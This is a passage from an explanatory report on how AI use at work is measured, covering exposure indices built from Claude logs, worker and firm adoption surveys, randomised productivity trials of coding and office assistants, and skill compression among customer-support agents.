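- U is 1 if the logs contain at least 100 work-related uses of the task, and 0 otherwise. Mouchel and colleagues put this threshold at about 0.0025% of traffic.
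- F is 1 if the task's beta score is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- α is a weight that runs from 0.5, if all the use is complementary, to 1, if all of it is automating.

The occupation's observed exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by the share of working time that each task takes.

The museum events coordinator, the invented job with a beta score of 0.4, illustrates how this works. The time shares and usage figures below are also invented, and α is assumed to rise linearly with the automating share.

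| Task | Share of time | Beta | Work uses in logs | Automating share | Task score | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the brochure | 10% | 1 | 2,000 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.060 |
| Translate the brochure | 5% | 1 | 900 | 80% | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Answer booking queries | 15% | 0.5 | 1,500 | 100% | 1 | 0.150 |
| Report ticket sales | 10% | 0.5 | 60 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Match invoices to contracts | 10% | 0.5 | 40 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
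| Edit photographs | 5% | 0.5 | 20 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Lead guided tours | 20% | 0 | 150 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Set out chairs, greet visitors, check fire exits | 25% | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | | | 0.255 |

The coordinator's observed exposure is about 0.26, compared with a beta of 0.35 under the same time weights. Booking queries count in full even though their beta is 0.5, because beta determines only whether a task can count. A task's observed exposure can therefore exceed its beta. The threshold also means that a small change in use can make the score jump. Another 40 automating uses of Claude for ticket sales would raise the coordinator's score from 0.255 to 0.355, even though work in museums would hardly have changed.

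Guided tours score zero because the 2023 raters judged that a language model could not halve the time a tour takes. The 150 recorded uses might come from guides who had Claude draft their scripts. Without the beta filter, those uses would count, and the total would rise to 0.375.

### The gap between feasible and observed

Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that AI could feasibly do 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, where they put observed exposure at 33%. The feasible share for office and administrative work is 90%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 74.5% according to The Decoder. Thirty percent of US workers are in occupations with zero observed exposure, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders.

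Because complementary use gets only half weight, computing's observed exposure of 33% could reflect recorded use on tasks that take up 33% to 66% of working time. If people used Claude for every computing task, but always in a complementary way, observed exposure would be only 50%. Part of the gap between 33% and 94% therefore comes from how the measure weights use.

Some of the gap reflects an absence of use. Eloundou and colleagues assign a beta of 1 to the task of authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could in theory speed it up, but they have not seen Claude do it. They suggest that legal constraints, specialised software and the need for human checks slow the adoption of AI for such tasks. Even if a model drafts the message to the pharmacy, someone with the authority to prescribe has to approve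 it.

The beta filter changes little in the aggregate, because tasks with a beta of 0 account for only 3% of Claude use. But because of the filter, observed exposure can't serve as an independent test of beta. Comparing the two measures can reveal feasible tasks that people don't do with Claude, but it can't reveal tasks that the 2023 raters wrongly gave a beta of 0, however often people do them with Claude.

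Massenkoff and McCrory report that the ranking of occupations barely changes under other reasonable choices of threshold and weights. They find that official US projections of job growth to 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points of observed exposure, while beta alone has no such relationship. They use the measure mainly to compare outcomes for more and less exposed workers. They find no clear effect on unemployment, but tentative signs of slower hiring of young workers.

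The time weights are a weaker point, because they come from Claude's own estimates of how long workers spend on each task. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the weights can matter. By Eloundou and colleagues' method, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, but those tasks, such as keeping treatment records, together take an estimated 16% of working time. Weighting by time also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, moving the top of the list from clerical towards analytical work. The paper's own estimates still depend on a language model, but the model only has to judge which of two tasks takes longer.

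### What the logs miss

Anthropic's index covers only the company's own users, who differ from the workforce as a whole. About 30% of the respondents to its survey work in computer and mathematical occupations, against 4% of US employees. The index doesn't record a lawyer's use of a specialised legal product or a clerk's use of Microsoft's Copilot, so work can have zero observed exposure even if some people do it with AI.

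Bick and colleagues calculated the share of AI use that went to each of 332 work activities in Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot logs and in their own national survey of US workers. The survey shares had a correlation of 0.34 with those from Claude, 0.11 with ChatGPT and 0.10 with Copilot. Correlations between the logs were only slightly higher, at 0.08 to 0.38.

The ten largest activities accounted for 46% to 61% of use in the logs and 22% in the survey. The difference seems to arise mostly because the classifier doesn't know the user's job. O\*NET tasks combine an activity with its purpose. An economics professor who asks for help with data is doing research, but the classifier can identify only data analysis, which O\*NET lists under other occupations. Conversations from many occupations therefore end up under generic tasks. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages were classified as editing written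 materials, a task found in the occupations of only 2.4% of workers.

Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few very large categories, were higher, at 0.35 to 0.57 between logs and the survey and 0.62 to 0.69 between sets of logs. The problem should affect observed exposure less than raw shares, since a task needs only 100 uses to count. But a professor's research task could still miss the threshold if the classifier assigned its conversations to another occupation.

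The table shows observed exposure next to the share of workers in the same occupation who told Bick and colleagues that they use generative AI for their job.

| Occupation | Observed exposure | Workers who use generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | 81.2% |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | 30.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | 26.7% |

The first column measures a weighted share of working time and the second a share of people, so they need not match. The gap between them in the lower two rows is still striking, though both figures could be right. Massenkoff and McCrory increasingly see the main customer service tasks in API traffic, where a company's software sends the requests. Such a system may answer a customer without a representative ever using it. Asking workers about their own use would miss this, and it is the kind of use most likely to reduce the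 need for staff. A few companies may also generate most of the traffic, since 100 uses are enough to count whether they come from one call centre or a thousand.

### Widespread but shallow

To find out which tasks people do with AI, Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important O\*NET activities for that worker's occupation. The worker ticked the activities that were part of the job, and then those that generative AI regularly helped with. Nearly 14,000 workers answered in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

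In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only about one occupation in six. It is highest among computer and information research scientists, at 87.3%, compared with 7.6% among receptionists and 5.3% among animal caretakers. Rates for single tasks are lower. The highest is 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and fewer than 3% of tasks exceed 50%.

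Beta explains about 40% of the variation in use between occupations. It predicts that 61% of medical secretaries use AI, but only 16.8% do, perhaps because they handle confidential records. Special education teachers use AI more than predicted, at 70.9% against 38.6%. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers with more freedom in how they do their jobs find uses that the scores don't capture. They can't test this directly, and some results look odd enough to suggest noise, such as the 60.7% of construction equipment operators who report using AI.

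Occupation explains less than 18% of the differences in AI use between workers. Across the individual tasks that workers do, the task alone explains 11% of the variation in use, and adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%. Age, sex, race and education account for very little of that increase. Experience with AI may account for more, since people who had already used it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. Early adopters may be keener to begin with, but two further tests that try to remove this bias also suggest that experience increases use.

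These figures probably understate use, because people may not notice AI that is built into other software. But many users use it only lightly. In the spring of 2026, AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours, which is about a sixth of the hours of those who had used it in the previous week, if they work average hours. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), 40.7% of workers in the same survey used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only 12% of workers, or about three in ten users, had used it daily in the previous week. Hartley and co-authors found a similar share of users, 33%, in a separate national survey in December.

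Gallup found that 52% of US workers used AI in the second quarter of 2026 (Semafor, *More US employees are using AI, poll finds*, 2026), compared with 45% in Bick and colleagues' survey. Gallup asks about AI in general and counts people who use it only a few times a year (North State Journal, *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll*, 2026). Only 15% of the workers Gallup surveyed use it daily, so occasional users probably account for much of the difference between the surveys.

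### Why surveys of firms give 18% and 78%

Results differ much more among surveys of firms than among surveys of workers. The Census Bureau asks a large sample of US businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The share that did was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter. Yotzov and co-authors instead draw on surveys of senior executives, including the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's. That survey implies that 78% of US workers are at firms that use AI. The table gives the figures for late 2025, when most of the surveys overlapped.

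| Who answered | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses (Census Bureau) | Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| Businesses (Census Bureau) | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers (Bick and colleagues) | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Executives (Atlanta Fed) | Workers at firms that use large language models | 54% |
| Executives (Atlanta Fed) | Workers at firms that use any AI | 78% |

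One reason for the differences is that most firms are small but most people work for large ones. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms and 27% of employment, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment. The Census Bureau reports that 18% of firms use AI and, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), that those firms employ 32% of workers. Both figures would result if, hypothetically, AI were used by 17% of firms with fewer than 50 employees, 25% of those with 50 to 99, 30% of those with 100 to 249, and 40% of those with 250 or more.

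Differences in samples and in the unit of measurement, firms or workers, explain part of the gap between 18% and 78%, and Allen thinks they matter most. But weighting the Census Bureau's answers by employment closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points. The rest must come largely from what the surveys ask, whom they ask and which firms reply.

The wording of survey questions has a large effect on reported AI use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out manufacturers that used a chatbot only for marketing. When it changed the question to cover any business function, the share of manufacturers reporting AI use rose by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling. Allen thinks firms may still take the new question to mean only substantial use. The executives' 78% figure covers every kind of AI, and 24 of those percentage points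 come from firms that use AI but not language models.

The Census Bureau's figures seem to undercount AI use. They imply that 32% of workers are at firms that use AI, but 41% of workers use it themselves. If each firm knew about and reported all its employees' use, the first share could not be lower than the second. Part of the gap may arise because the worker survey also covers people outside private business. Some employees also use chatbots without telling their managers, though Allen doubts that this is still a major cause, given how many executives report AI use. Another 10% to 11% of businesses answer the Census Bureau's question with "do not know".

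Executives may instead overstate their firms' use of AI. Allen suggests that senior leaders now feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency measure, which could raise the 78%, but nobody has measured by how much. That figure also includes any firm that uses AI, however little. When the Atlanta Fed asked the executives about their own use, the most common answer, given by 35%, was up to an hour a week.

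## Productivity: how much faster or better people work with AI in trials

People can use AI every day without working any faster, so researchers run randomised trials to test whether it speeds them up. In laboratory trials, everyone does the same prescribed task, whereas in field experiments people do their normal jobs. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes a trade-off: laboratory trials isolate the tool's effect but often lack realism, while field experiments capture how people behave at work.

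### Time, quality and tasks completed

Many trials report how long people take, and the percentages are easy to misread. If a letter takes 60 minutes without AI and 40 minutes with it, the time falls by a third, which means the worker can write 50% more letters in an hour. Papers often describe this as "33% faster", although the worker is 50% faster.

Time savings also don't measure whether a task was worth doing. The research organisation METR (2026) gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data, which would have taken much longer without AI but isn't very important to the project. A trial that timed this task would record a large time saving, even though the dashboard adds little value.

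In trials of writing and analysis, graders usually also score the quality of the work. The scores depend on who the graders are, and a grader may give a high score to a fluent answer that is wrong.

Field experiments in software companies often count finished work instead, usually in pull requests, which are programmers' requests to merge code into a shared project. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that AI can raise these counts without raising productivity, for example if programmers split the same work into smaller pieces.

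### One programming task

The best-known productivity figure for AI comes from a trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, in May and June 2022 and asked each to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot. The other 50 could search the internet but not use Copilot. At the time, Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. The trial timed each programmer until the code passed twelve automatic checks.

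Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, which is equivalent to between 27% more output per hour and nine times as much. The trial is therefore good evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but it gives only a rough idea of how much. The comparison also leaves out everyone who didn't finish, so the two groups of finishers may have differed in skill.

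Several features of the trial favoured a large effect. The task was small and self-contained, and Becker and colleagues note that it probably resembled much of the code the model had trained on. Participants earned $160 if they finished within half an hour but only $20 if they took more than two and a half hours, so they had little reason to polish their work. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

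In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a harder task, a complex assignment of the kind found in a large firm, with or without three AI features that Google used in the summer of 2024. The engineers with AI took about 21% less time, again with a wide confidence interval. Paradis and colleagues warn against assuming that an effect from a laboratory study applies more broadly or to other tools. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), every later extension to a broader population has shown a smaller effect than the Copilot trial.

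### Developers at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials of Copilot that Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had run for their own purposes. About 5,000 developers took part while doing their ordinary jobs. In 2022 and 2023, Copilot completed code as the developer typed but could not carry out a whole assignment alone.

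At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and across the companies 30% to 40% never tried it. Cui and colleagues therefore separate the effect of offering the tool from the effect of using it. For example, if an offer raises average output by 10%, 40% of the people who receive it use the tool, and the offer has no effect on the rest, then users gained 25% on average. The table gives effects on users estimated this way, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

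| Company | Dates of trial | Developers | Change in weekly pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | 1,746 | +27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | Jul to Dec 2023 | 320 | +18% | −19% to 55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | Sept to Oct 2023 | 3,054 | +54% | −30% to 138% |
| All three combined | | | +26% | 6% to 46% |

The estimates are imprecise even with thousands of developers. A Microsoft developer completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks, so output varies a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. The companies also ended the comparisons early. At Microsoft, take-up rose only after reminder emails in February 2023, and the control group got access that April.

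The true effect may be below 26%. Accenture abandoned another trial after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. That trial's results are very noisy, but including them lowers the combined estimate to 21%. Cui and colleagues also compared developers before and after they adopted Copilot with developers who had not yet adopted it, a method that relies less on the random assignment. This gives a gain of 6%, with a much narrower interval of about 3% to 10%. If the tool helped all developers equally, a gain of 6% to 10% would be compatible with the results of both methods.

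The evidence on code quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a somewhat larger share of pull requests from Copilot users. At Accenture, the share of compilations that succeeded fell by 17% among Copilot users, perhaps because they accepted suggestions and then compiled the code to look for errors.

### Consultants, and a task chosen to defeat the AI

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. About half the consultants did 18 tasks involved in inventing and launching a new shoe, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The rest studied a spreadsheet and interview notes from a fictional company and recommended which of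 its brands had the most potential.

| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks** | | | |
| Quality, on a 10-point scale | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand problem** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence and persuasiveness, on a 10-point scale | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

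On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI did better on every measure, and the quality gains have narrow intervals of roughly 1.2 to 1.6 points. However, the size of the gains depends on the grader. Product-design students with footwear experience rated the AI users' ideas on the first task, a list of ideas for shoes, 12% to 14% more creative than the control group's. The original graders had put the gain in overall quality across all 18 tasks at 30% to 34%.

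On the brand problem, consultants using GPT-4 were less likely to be right than those without AI, by 14 percentage points with GPT-4 alone (interval 3 to 24) and 25 points with GPT-4 plus instruction in using it (14 to 35). The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 missed these details when consultants just pasted in the material. AI users also wrote more persuasive recommendations, even when the recommendations were wrong. The graders who scored persuasiveness did not know the right answer, so a manager judging the same way could have preferred the worse advice.

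Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task a jagged technological frontier. AI helps with some tasks and harms performance on others that seem about equally difficult to a person. The trial shows that tasks of the harmful kind exist within one profession, but not how common they are, because the researchers and the firm designed and pretested the brand problem so that GPT-4 would fail without close human guidance. Later models can probably solve that problem. Workers would still need to know where a new model fails, and the consultants often didn't know this about GPT-4, even on familiar kinds of problem.

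### Less time on email, the same time in meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software, and the trial compared them with colleagues at the same firm for six months. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft. The data came from the software, which recorded when people opened emails or joined meetings but not what they wrote.

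Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours (interval about 0.9 to 1.7). Dillon and colleagues estimate that email time fell by 3.6 hours, or 31%, for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. Workers replied to as many conversations as before, so they did not save the time by ignoring colleagues. Regular users also gained about four hours a week of email-free time in blocks of at least 30 minutes.

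Time in meetings did not change significantly, although workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. The companion report *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) mentions as many firms where meeting time fell significantly as firms where it rose significantly. Meeting summaries might let workers skip some meetings, or they might encourage teams to do more of their work in meetings. Dillon and colleagues favour the explanation that workers can change how they handle email on their own but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with access to Copilot.

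The effect on documents was somewhere in between. Workers took as long as before to finish documents they wrote alone, but regular users finished documents with several authors about 25% sooner. The number of completed documents hardly changed. The trial measured how people spent their time, not what they produced, so its results don't directly show a productivity gain.

### Slower with AI and convinced of the opposite

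Becker and colleagues, who worked at METR, designed their trial to avoid both artificial tasks and shifting measures of output. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Between February and June 2025, most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

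The quantity of interest was

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

S is the proportional change in the time a task takes, so a value of −0.5 would mean that AI halved the time. The trial found S = 0.19, meaning tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that.

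The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%. The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time each task took, so they misjudged the effect of AI specifically rather than work in general. One possible reason is that work with AI felt easier, as some of them reported, but the evidence for this is unclear.

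People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial guessed that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, less than the measured saving. They were writing a small program from scratch and may not have known how long it would have taken without Copilot.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI. They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked information about their unwritten conventions. Its output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output. Inexperience with Cursor did not explain the slowdown, as developers who had used it before slowed down to a similar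 degree.

The result applies to experts in mature projects with high standards. Becker and colleagues say that AI might speed up work on a small new program or in unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to change the result even for the people in their trial. The sample was also small, with only sixteen developers, and the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

### Developers who will not work without AI

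METR began another trial in August 2025, after developers had started to use agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can edit files and run tests with little supervision. Ten developers from the original trial and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks, again with AI allowed on a random selection of them. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

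METR regards these figures as unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, so the lower rate probably also discouraged people. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

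Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time by 90% on two of them and makes no difference to the other eight. The average saving is 18%, but if the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, finds some support for this concern among the tasks that developers did submit. The estimated saving was 6% overall but 12% on tasks that they had expected AI to shorten substantially. Including the missing tasks would therefore probably have raised the average.

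Agents also made time harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It considers the data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

People's own estimates are far higher. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, whereas an 18% cut in time means working 1.2 times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, the medians fell to between 1.4 and 2 times. Some of the difference arises because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have bothered with.

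METR is cautious about these answers too. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR inspected the published work of two people who had claimed very large gains and judged both claims exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Still, developers' refusal of $50 an hour is stronger evidence than their stated opinions, and it suggests that many of them value AI, either for its speed or because it makes the work less tiring.

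Other research on agents compares projects or developers without random assignment. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a difference-in-differences study of projects that adopted Cursor. The projects produced code faster in the first two months, but warnings from automatic checks and the complexity of the code increased over time. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) tracks which programming languages developers on GitHub work in over 28 months. If an agent lets someone write software in a language they never learned, a trial that times familiar tasks won't measure that benefit.

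### Averages over many studies

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combine the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and estimate that generative AI raises productivity by 17% on average across many tasks, sectors and methods. They find some evidence that gains are larger in experiments than in studies without random assignment. A version of the meta-analysis that covers 45 papers includes only studies of real-life tasks, mostly with employees, and excludes academic assignments.

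*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning in programming* (2026) combines 16 estimates. It measures effects in standard deviations, which describe how much programmers typically differ from one another, so that studies of time can be compared with studies of output. The average gain is 0.33 standard deviations, a moderate effect, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.58. But the true effects differ widely between settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.47. If they follow a bell curve, AI would reduce productivity in about a quarter of settings. A slowdown like the one in METR's first trial is therefore not very unusual, and the average does not reliably predict the effect in any particular workplace.

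*AutoAnalysis* (2026), which updates itself as new experiments appear, compares people working with AI to people working alone in 451 experiments. In 54, it compares them to the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. People working with AI did worse in this second comparison, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without the outliers. Workers can still gain a lot from AI in such cases. For example, if a person scores 50 alone, the AI scores 80 alone and the two score 70 together, AI has helped the person a lot, but the employer would get a better result from the AI alone. The second comparison is therefore more relevant to decisions about automation than to whether a worker should use AI.

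Most of the experiments used old models. METR notes that, apart from its own two trials, the most relevant experiments on software development typically date from 2024 or earlier. The agents of late 2026 can do much more than the Copilot of 2022, so a gain or a failure measured in 2023 is weak evidence of the size of today's effects.

### From one task to months of ordinary work

The table puts the main results on a common scale by converting changes in time taken into changes in output per hour. For office workers, it makes the generous assumption that they work a 40-hour week and use all the time saved for extra work.

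| Trial | Work | Measured result | Implied change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | One small program | 56% less time | +126% |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023 | 18 short consulting tasks | 25% less time | +34% |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | One complex program | 21% less time | +27% |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | Months of normal work | 26% more pull requests | +26% |
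| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Developers' own tasks | 19% more time | −16% |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Developers' own tasks | 18% less time | +22% |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | Developers' own tasks | 4% less time | +4% |
| Dillon and colleagues, 2023–24 | Six months of office work | 1.3 hours less email a week | +3% |

Gains tend to be smaller in ordinary work than in laboratory trials, but they do not shrink steadily as conditions become more realistic, and the trials also differ in tool, date and profession. Comparing trials of the same kind of task is more informative. Dillon and colleagues found that Copilot sped up work on documents far less than ChatGPT sped up professional writing in Noy and Zhang's laboratory trial.

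Much of the drop in gains from laboratory to workplace occurs because researchers choose laboratory tasks that suit the tool, and those tasks fill only part of a working week. If AI cuts the time for writing new code by 56%, and a developer spends a fifth of the week on that, it saves 11% of the week. The rest goes on things like meetings, reviews and finding out what a client wants, where AI may help less.

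People also use the tool less at work than in a laboratory, where researchers give it to them and tell them what to do. Workers with access to Copilot used it in 41% of weeks on average, with firms ranging from 6% to 75%. This is why the effect is 3.6 hours among regular users but 1.3 hours among everyone with access. Some workers in the control group probably used ChatGPT, which would further reduce Copilot's measured effect.

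Output also has to meet more requirements in ordinary work. The simple web server that freelancers wrote in one trial had to pass twelve tests, whereas a change to a mature open-source project has to satisfy a reviewer, follow unwritten conventions and work with a million other lines of code. Checking and correcting AI output takes up part of the time saved. When several people depend on one another's work, as in meetings, time saved by one person may not make the whole task any shorter.

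The small time savings that US workers report across the whole job are not unusual. The ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a review of evidence from seven countries by the United Nations labour agency, puts workers' own estimates of time saved at a few per cent of working hours. It describes the productivity gains as real but uneven and often unverified.

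The gains could grow as people learn and firms reorganise. A less rigorous comparison by Cui and colleagues suggests that Copilot's effect increased with experience, but their experimental estimates are too imprecise to confirm this. In Dillon and colleagues' trial, the share of workers using the tool each week fell from a peak of 55% to about 37% in the last two months. They still expect larger changes once whole organisations adapt. Their trial could not test this because only about one of a worker's closest colleagues had a licence.

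## Experience: why less experienced workers often gain the most

In several early trials, including those with freelance programmers and with consultants, the people who did worst without AI improved the most with it. Economists call this narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger workers skill compression. Earlier office computers mostly widened the gap because they helped skilled workers more. The fullest evidence on compression comes from customer support, where firms record every conversation and can measure each worker's output.

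### An assistant for support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 agents who provided customer support for a large company that sells business software to small American firms. The agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines, answered technical questions by text chat. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent diagnosing the problem.

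The assistant was older than ChatGPT. Its developer built it on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and trained it further on the company's chats, labelled with details such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The training gave more weight to chats by the company's best agents. Only agents saw the assistant's suggested replies and links to technical documents, and they could send, edit or ignore each suggestion.

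The company introduced the assistant gradually because each agent had to attend a three-hour online session, only two people taught the sessions, and the budget covered a limited number of licences. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that enough people stayed at work. In the average team, 5% of agents had the assistant in October 2020 and about 70% in January 2021. This staggered roll-out allowed a difference-in-differences comparison between agents who had just received the assistant and agents who did not yet have it. The comparison also controlled for lasting differences between individuals and the ordinary effect of time on the job.

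The main measure was the number of issues an agent resolved per hour. Before the assistant was introduced, agents handled 2.4 chats per hour and resolved 82% of them, or about 1.97 issues per hour. With it, they resolved 0.30 more issues per hour, a gain of 15%. Chats became 8.5% shorter, and agents handled more of them at the same time. The share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction did not change significantly.

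Managers decided which agents got the assistant first, and those they chose were already better, resolving 2.0 issues per hour against 1.7 for agents who never got it. The estimated gain is 15% after adjusting for lasting differences between agents and 24% without that adjustment. A small pilot in August 2020 assigned agents at random and gave a similar result, but the researchers could identify only the 22 agents who received the assistant and had to compare them with everyone else. The estimated gain was larger, at 0.55 issues per hour, when they used the date an agent's team first got access, which managers had less reason to base on one person's performance.

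### Gains by skill and by time on the job

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by an index of speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over three months. The bottom fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour with the assistant, and the top fifth showed no significant change. The pattern by time on the job was similar. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 issues per hour, and those with more than a year gained nothing. (In a 2023 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported gains of 14% on average and 34% for novices.)

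New agents resolved about 1.8 issues per hour at first. Without the assistant, they took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Agents who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five. A third group got the assistant in their fifth month, and from then on they improved as fast as the agents who had started with it.

The best agents' resolution rates and customer satisfaction both fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted them, or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. The top agents increased the share of suggestions they followed as quickly as everyone else, although they had little to gain from them.

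Mean reversion could produce a similar pattern without any effect of AI. An agent who ranks last partly through bad luck will probably do better next time, and one who ranks first partly through good luck will probably do worse. To check for this, the researchers plotted the output of the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of agents before and after they got access to the AI. All three groups improved afterwards, whereas mean reversion should have lowered the strongest third's output.

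### Whether the tool spreads the best agents' habits

If the assistant passes on what good agents do, weaker agents should start to write like stronger ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how similar the agents' chats were in meaning, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The similarity between weak and strong agents stayed at about 0.55 without the assistant and rose to 0.61 with it. Even a strong agent's own chats from before and after the assistant's introduction had a similarity of only 0.67, so the increase was about half of the most that could be expected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because customers' questions also affect what agents write.

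The gains also depended on how familiar a problem was. The assistant cut chat time by about 10% for payroll and account questions, which made up half of all chats and were already familiar to agents. It cut time by 14% for moderately rare topics and by 11% for the rarest, for which it had few examples to learn from. Among equally common topics, agents saved 15% of chat time on the problems they had personally seen least and 10% on those they had seen most.

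Software outages, when agents had to work without the assistant for a few minutes or hours, help show whether they had learned from its suggestions or only copied them. During outages, agents who had used the assistant for only a month were hardly faster than before they got it, but after three months of use they were clearly faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the researchers could measure only how long chats lasted, not whether agents solved the problem.

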